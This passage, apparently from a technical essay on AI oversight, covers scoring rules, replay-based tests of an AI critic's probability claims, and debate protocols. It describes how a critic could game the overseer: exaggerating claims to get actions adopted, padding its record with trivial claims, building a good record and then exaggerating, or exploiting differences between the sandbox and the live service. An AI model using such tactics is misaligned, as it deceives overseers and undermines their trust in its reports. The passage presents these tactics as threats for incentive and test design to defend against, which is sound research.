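The critic can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if q = p. Stating 0.9 when the truth is 0.5 gives an average penalty of 0.41, which is 0.16 more than the 0.25 for stating 0.5. If the truth is 0.8, an honest claim receives a penalty of 0.04 after a success and 0.64 after a failure. The average is 0.16, the lowest any claim could get. One replay per claim is enough for this incentive, although it gives little evidence about whether the claim is true. If the overseer replays the claim with probability π, dividing the penalty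 by π keeps the average the same.

For a contrast claim, the critic can state the difference d in success rates. The overseer can then replay each action once and apply the penalty (d − (Y_B − Y_A))², which is also lowest on average when d is the true difference.

The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations only slightly, so a critic with an outside interest in the verdict may gain by exaggerating. Suppose the overseer adopts any action with a stated probability of at least 0.8, and adoption is worth $10 to the critic. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.8 adds only 0.01 to the average penalty. The overseer would have to charge $1,000 per point of penalty to cancel the critic's $10 gain. An honest claim of 0.8 would then cost the critic $160 on average, unless the overseer added a fixed payment to offset it.

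*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a general construction that works better here. Any decision gives rise to a proper scoring rule if the forecaster bears the loss from acting on its forecast. For a threshold of 0.8, the overseer could pay the critic k(Y − 0.8) if the stated probability is at least 0.8, and nothing otherwise. If the true probability is 0.7, a critic that claims at least 0.8 loses 0.1k on average, so k = $100 cancels the $10 gain. This rule treats claims of 0.85 and 0.95 the same because both lead to the same decision. It also doesn't deter a critic from exaggerating when its action succeeds 79% of the time, though adopting that action would do little harm. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops payments that account for the expert's interest in the decision, which requires knowing something about that interest.

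### Testing the claimant across many claims

Single replays of many different claims can show that a critic exaggerates, even if they settle none of the claims. Suppose the critic states 90% for a large number of actions that actually succeed 80% of the time. One failed replay only doubles the odds that it is exaggerating (0.2/0.1). With n replays, each of a different claim, the normal approximation for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power gives

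√n = (1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842√(0.8 × 0.2))/0.1 = 8.30,

so n is about 69. At step 43, these replays would cost about $26, less than four 18-replay tests of single claims.

Because failures are counted in whole numbers, the exact number of replays required is again slightly larger. With 69 replays, the overseer can accuse the critic of exaggerating after 12 or more failures. This wrongly accuses an honest critic 4.0% of the time and catches the exaggerating one 75% of the time. With 78 replays and an accusation after 13 or more failures, the rates are 4.5% and 81%.

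The actions don't all need the same success probability, because differences between them only make the total number of successes less variable. The replays do have to be independent, so the overseer should spread them over different days. The overseer also has to pick the claims to test at random, after the critic has stated its probabilities. If the critic's own model runs the continuations, it may work harder after its preferred action than after the original one, so someone else should run them.

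A critic can pass this test by padding its record. For every action that works 60% of the time, it adds three trivial ones that always work, and states a 90% chance of success for all four. The average success rate is then 90%, as stated. The errors of 30 and 10 points still worsen the critic's Brier score by an average of 0.03 per claim. The overseer can also test important claims separately from trivial ones. Charging a fee for each claim would discourage padding.

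A critic can also pass by stating the same average probability for every proposal. If 60% of its proposals work, it can say 60% every time and match the overall success rate without knowing which ones will work. Its average Brier penalty is 0.24, compared with zero for a critic who knows which proposals always work and which never do. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) reviews the theory of testing forecasters. Without further assumptions, no test of a single forecaster can distinguish one who knows the true probabilities from an uninformed one who is trying to pass. Tests that compare two forecasters can identify the better-informed one, which is a reason to score several critics on the same claims.

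A critic may also build a good record and then exaggerate once the testing stops, or return under a new name after an accusation. The overseer therefore has to keep replaying a few randomly chosen claims, and shouldn't give a new critic the trust that comes with a good record.

### When only the chosen action has an outcome

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes how an expert can gain by lying when the rejected option is never tested. In its example, a manager will hire one of two developers and pays experts for improving the current forecasts, which give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. One expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the manager hires B, nobody finds out how A would have done, so the expert earns nothing for correcting A's figure. The expert does better by claiming that B's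 chance is below 70%, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improved forecast.

Chen and colleagues prove that payments can make honesty uniquely best for each forecast if and only if every action has some chance of selection. Two experts who disagree only about an action that nobody will take have the same expected payments, just as with claims that the overseer never replays. Dividing each action's score by its chance of selection, as with the penalties for randomly replayed claims, leaves the expert with no reason to influence which action is chosen.

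This solution requires the manager to occasionally hire the worse candidate. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that making such choices rare makes payments highly variable. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss grows without bound as the probability of such a choice approaches zero. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a way to always take the best-looking action by making several experts compete for a fixed total score.

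An overseer with snapshots can use the best-looking action on the live service and randomise only which actions to replay in a sandbox. The overseer can then check forecasts about rejected actions too, and trying a bad action costs 37 cents and doesn't cause an outage. Every action the critic makes a claim about still needs some chance of replay, but if the overseer replays all of them once, the scores need no extra weights. This relies on the sandbox behaving like the live service. A critic who knows of a difference could gain by forecasting what happens in the sandbox instead.

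Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a principal who always follows the expert's recommendation. It shows that the Brier score fails in this case because it gives the expert a reason to prefer actions with predictable results to actions with good ones. An honest forecaster's penalty is zero for an action that always fails, but averages 0.16 for a rollback that works 80% of the time. Replays can create the same incentive if the critic chooses which actions to make claims about.

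Their solution resembles giving the expert shares in the project, with a payment that rises linearly with the value of the outcome. One such rule pays qY − q²/2, where q is the expert's reported probability of success and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This equals half a point for a success minus half the Brier penalty. If the true probability is p, the average payment is highest at q = p, where it equals p²/2.

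| Recommended action | Success probability | Average Brier penalty | Average payment with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Restart | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Deleting the configuration | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that under such payments the expert has a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value, but nothing else. When the outcome is just success or failure, the expected value is the success probability, so the overseer loses no information about the recommended action. But it learns nothing about the other actions unless it also scores replays of them.

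Babichenko's results limit what an observer can learn from the record alone. A decision-maker and an adviser each choose an action in every period, and the observer sees only the outcome of the decision-maker's choice. If both choose at the same time, averaging a suitable score over many periods identifies the better-informed one. If one responds to the other, no such score works in general. When the decision-maker goes first, as an agent does when a critic objects afterwards, no score works even if the only choice is between a safe option and a risky one. Even in the simultaneous case, the decision-maker starts choosing actions to pass the test, so with two actions no score can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable welfare. Replaying the critic's alternative supplies the missing outcome, which turns the question into an ordinary contrast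 claim.

### Letting an opponent choose where to sample

A critic may support a claim with a multi-step argument. For example, it may say that the server loads the old configuration with probability 0.95, that the errors then stop with probability 0.9, and that the agent leaves the repair alone with probability 0.94, for a combined probability of about 0.80. An opponent who knows that one of these figures is wrong can point to it, and the overseer then needs to sample only that event. Without an opponent, an overseer who checked one random step of a 17-step argument would find a single false step only 6% of the time.

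This is the idea behind debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extends it to random outcomes. Debater A claims that a computation of T steps ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. At each step, A states the probability that the next result is 1. Both debaters then contribute a random number, and the sum determines the result, so neither can bias the draw as long as the other is honest. Debater B can stop the debate at any step. The judge then samples only that step repeatedly, given everything before it, and rejects A's claim if the stated probability is too far from the observed rate. If B never stops the debate, the final result determines the verdict.

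They prove that, with the right strategies, a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false one (where the probability of "yes" is below 1/3) wins with probability at most 2/5, however much computing power the dishonest side has. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The theorem holds only if changing every random answer's probability by at most ε changes the final probability by less than Kε. The debaters must also be able to question separate copies of each other that can't communicate. An honest debater needs accurate estimates of every step, and the judge needs independent samples of the disputed step.

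The number of samples the judge draws grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. The constants in the proof are large, however. For K = 1, the judge draws about 20 million samples because it checks the stated probability to within 1/600. In an argument whose steps must all succeed, K can be as large as the number of steps, so 17 steps could require 289 times as many samples as K = 1. The researchers also verified the theorem with the proof-checking program Lean, using different constants.

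A looser version might still be practical. About 100 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within 10 points. If the disputed event is the agent's next action at step 43, each sample is a single model call costing about 2 cents, so the total is about $2, compared with $7 for 18 full replays. A snapshot at the disputed step would provide the independent samples. But the opponent also has to find the wrong figure, and in the published protocol it does so by sampling every step itself. Debate therefore saves the overseer money only if someone else pays for that sampling or the opponent already knows which figure is wrong.

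An opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest debater could claim that a large number has no factors and split the possible factors into ranges. Both sides can calculate quickly that a factor exists, but finding the range that contains it may be practically impossible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by having one debater, the prover, split the claim into parts and the other, the estimator, assign a probability to each. The prover, not the estimator, then picks the part to examine further and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction, so it can't benefit from a flaw that neither side can locate.

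An honest prover can win only if it can answer every part correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if the argument is unstable, using somewhat more computation than the prover. These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so they don't ensure a correct verdict on any one claim. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing the definition of stability. The theorem assumes that the final judgement is the same every time. An overseer could approximate this by asking whether a success probability is above a threshold and running enough replays to make mistakes rare, but the proof doesn't cover the mistakes that remain.

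Neither debate paper reports an experiment. The closest tests settle disputes by running a check, but they don't repeat random continuations. In *CoEvo* (2026), a model produces several chains of reasoning. Where they disagree, a challenger names a query that would decide between them, and a program runs it. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that critics in a data-cleaning task made results worse when they could only write text. Letting them run code removed the harm. When their objections also had to be supported by evidence from the data, Claude's score rose to 0.867, compared with 0.814 without a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes critics who based their objections to a program on incorrect traces of it, which can look convincing to a reviewer who doesn't run the code.

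Checking claims only when an opponent objects misses errors that both sides share. *VeriHarness* (2026) compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of professional tasks, and 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were judged incorrect. Some of the random replays should therefore test claims that nobody disputes.
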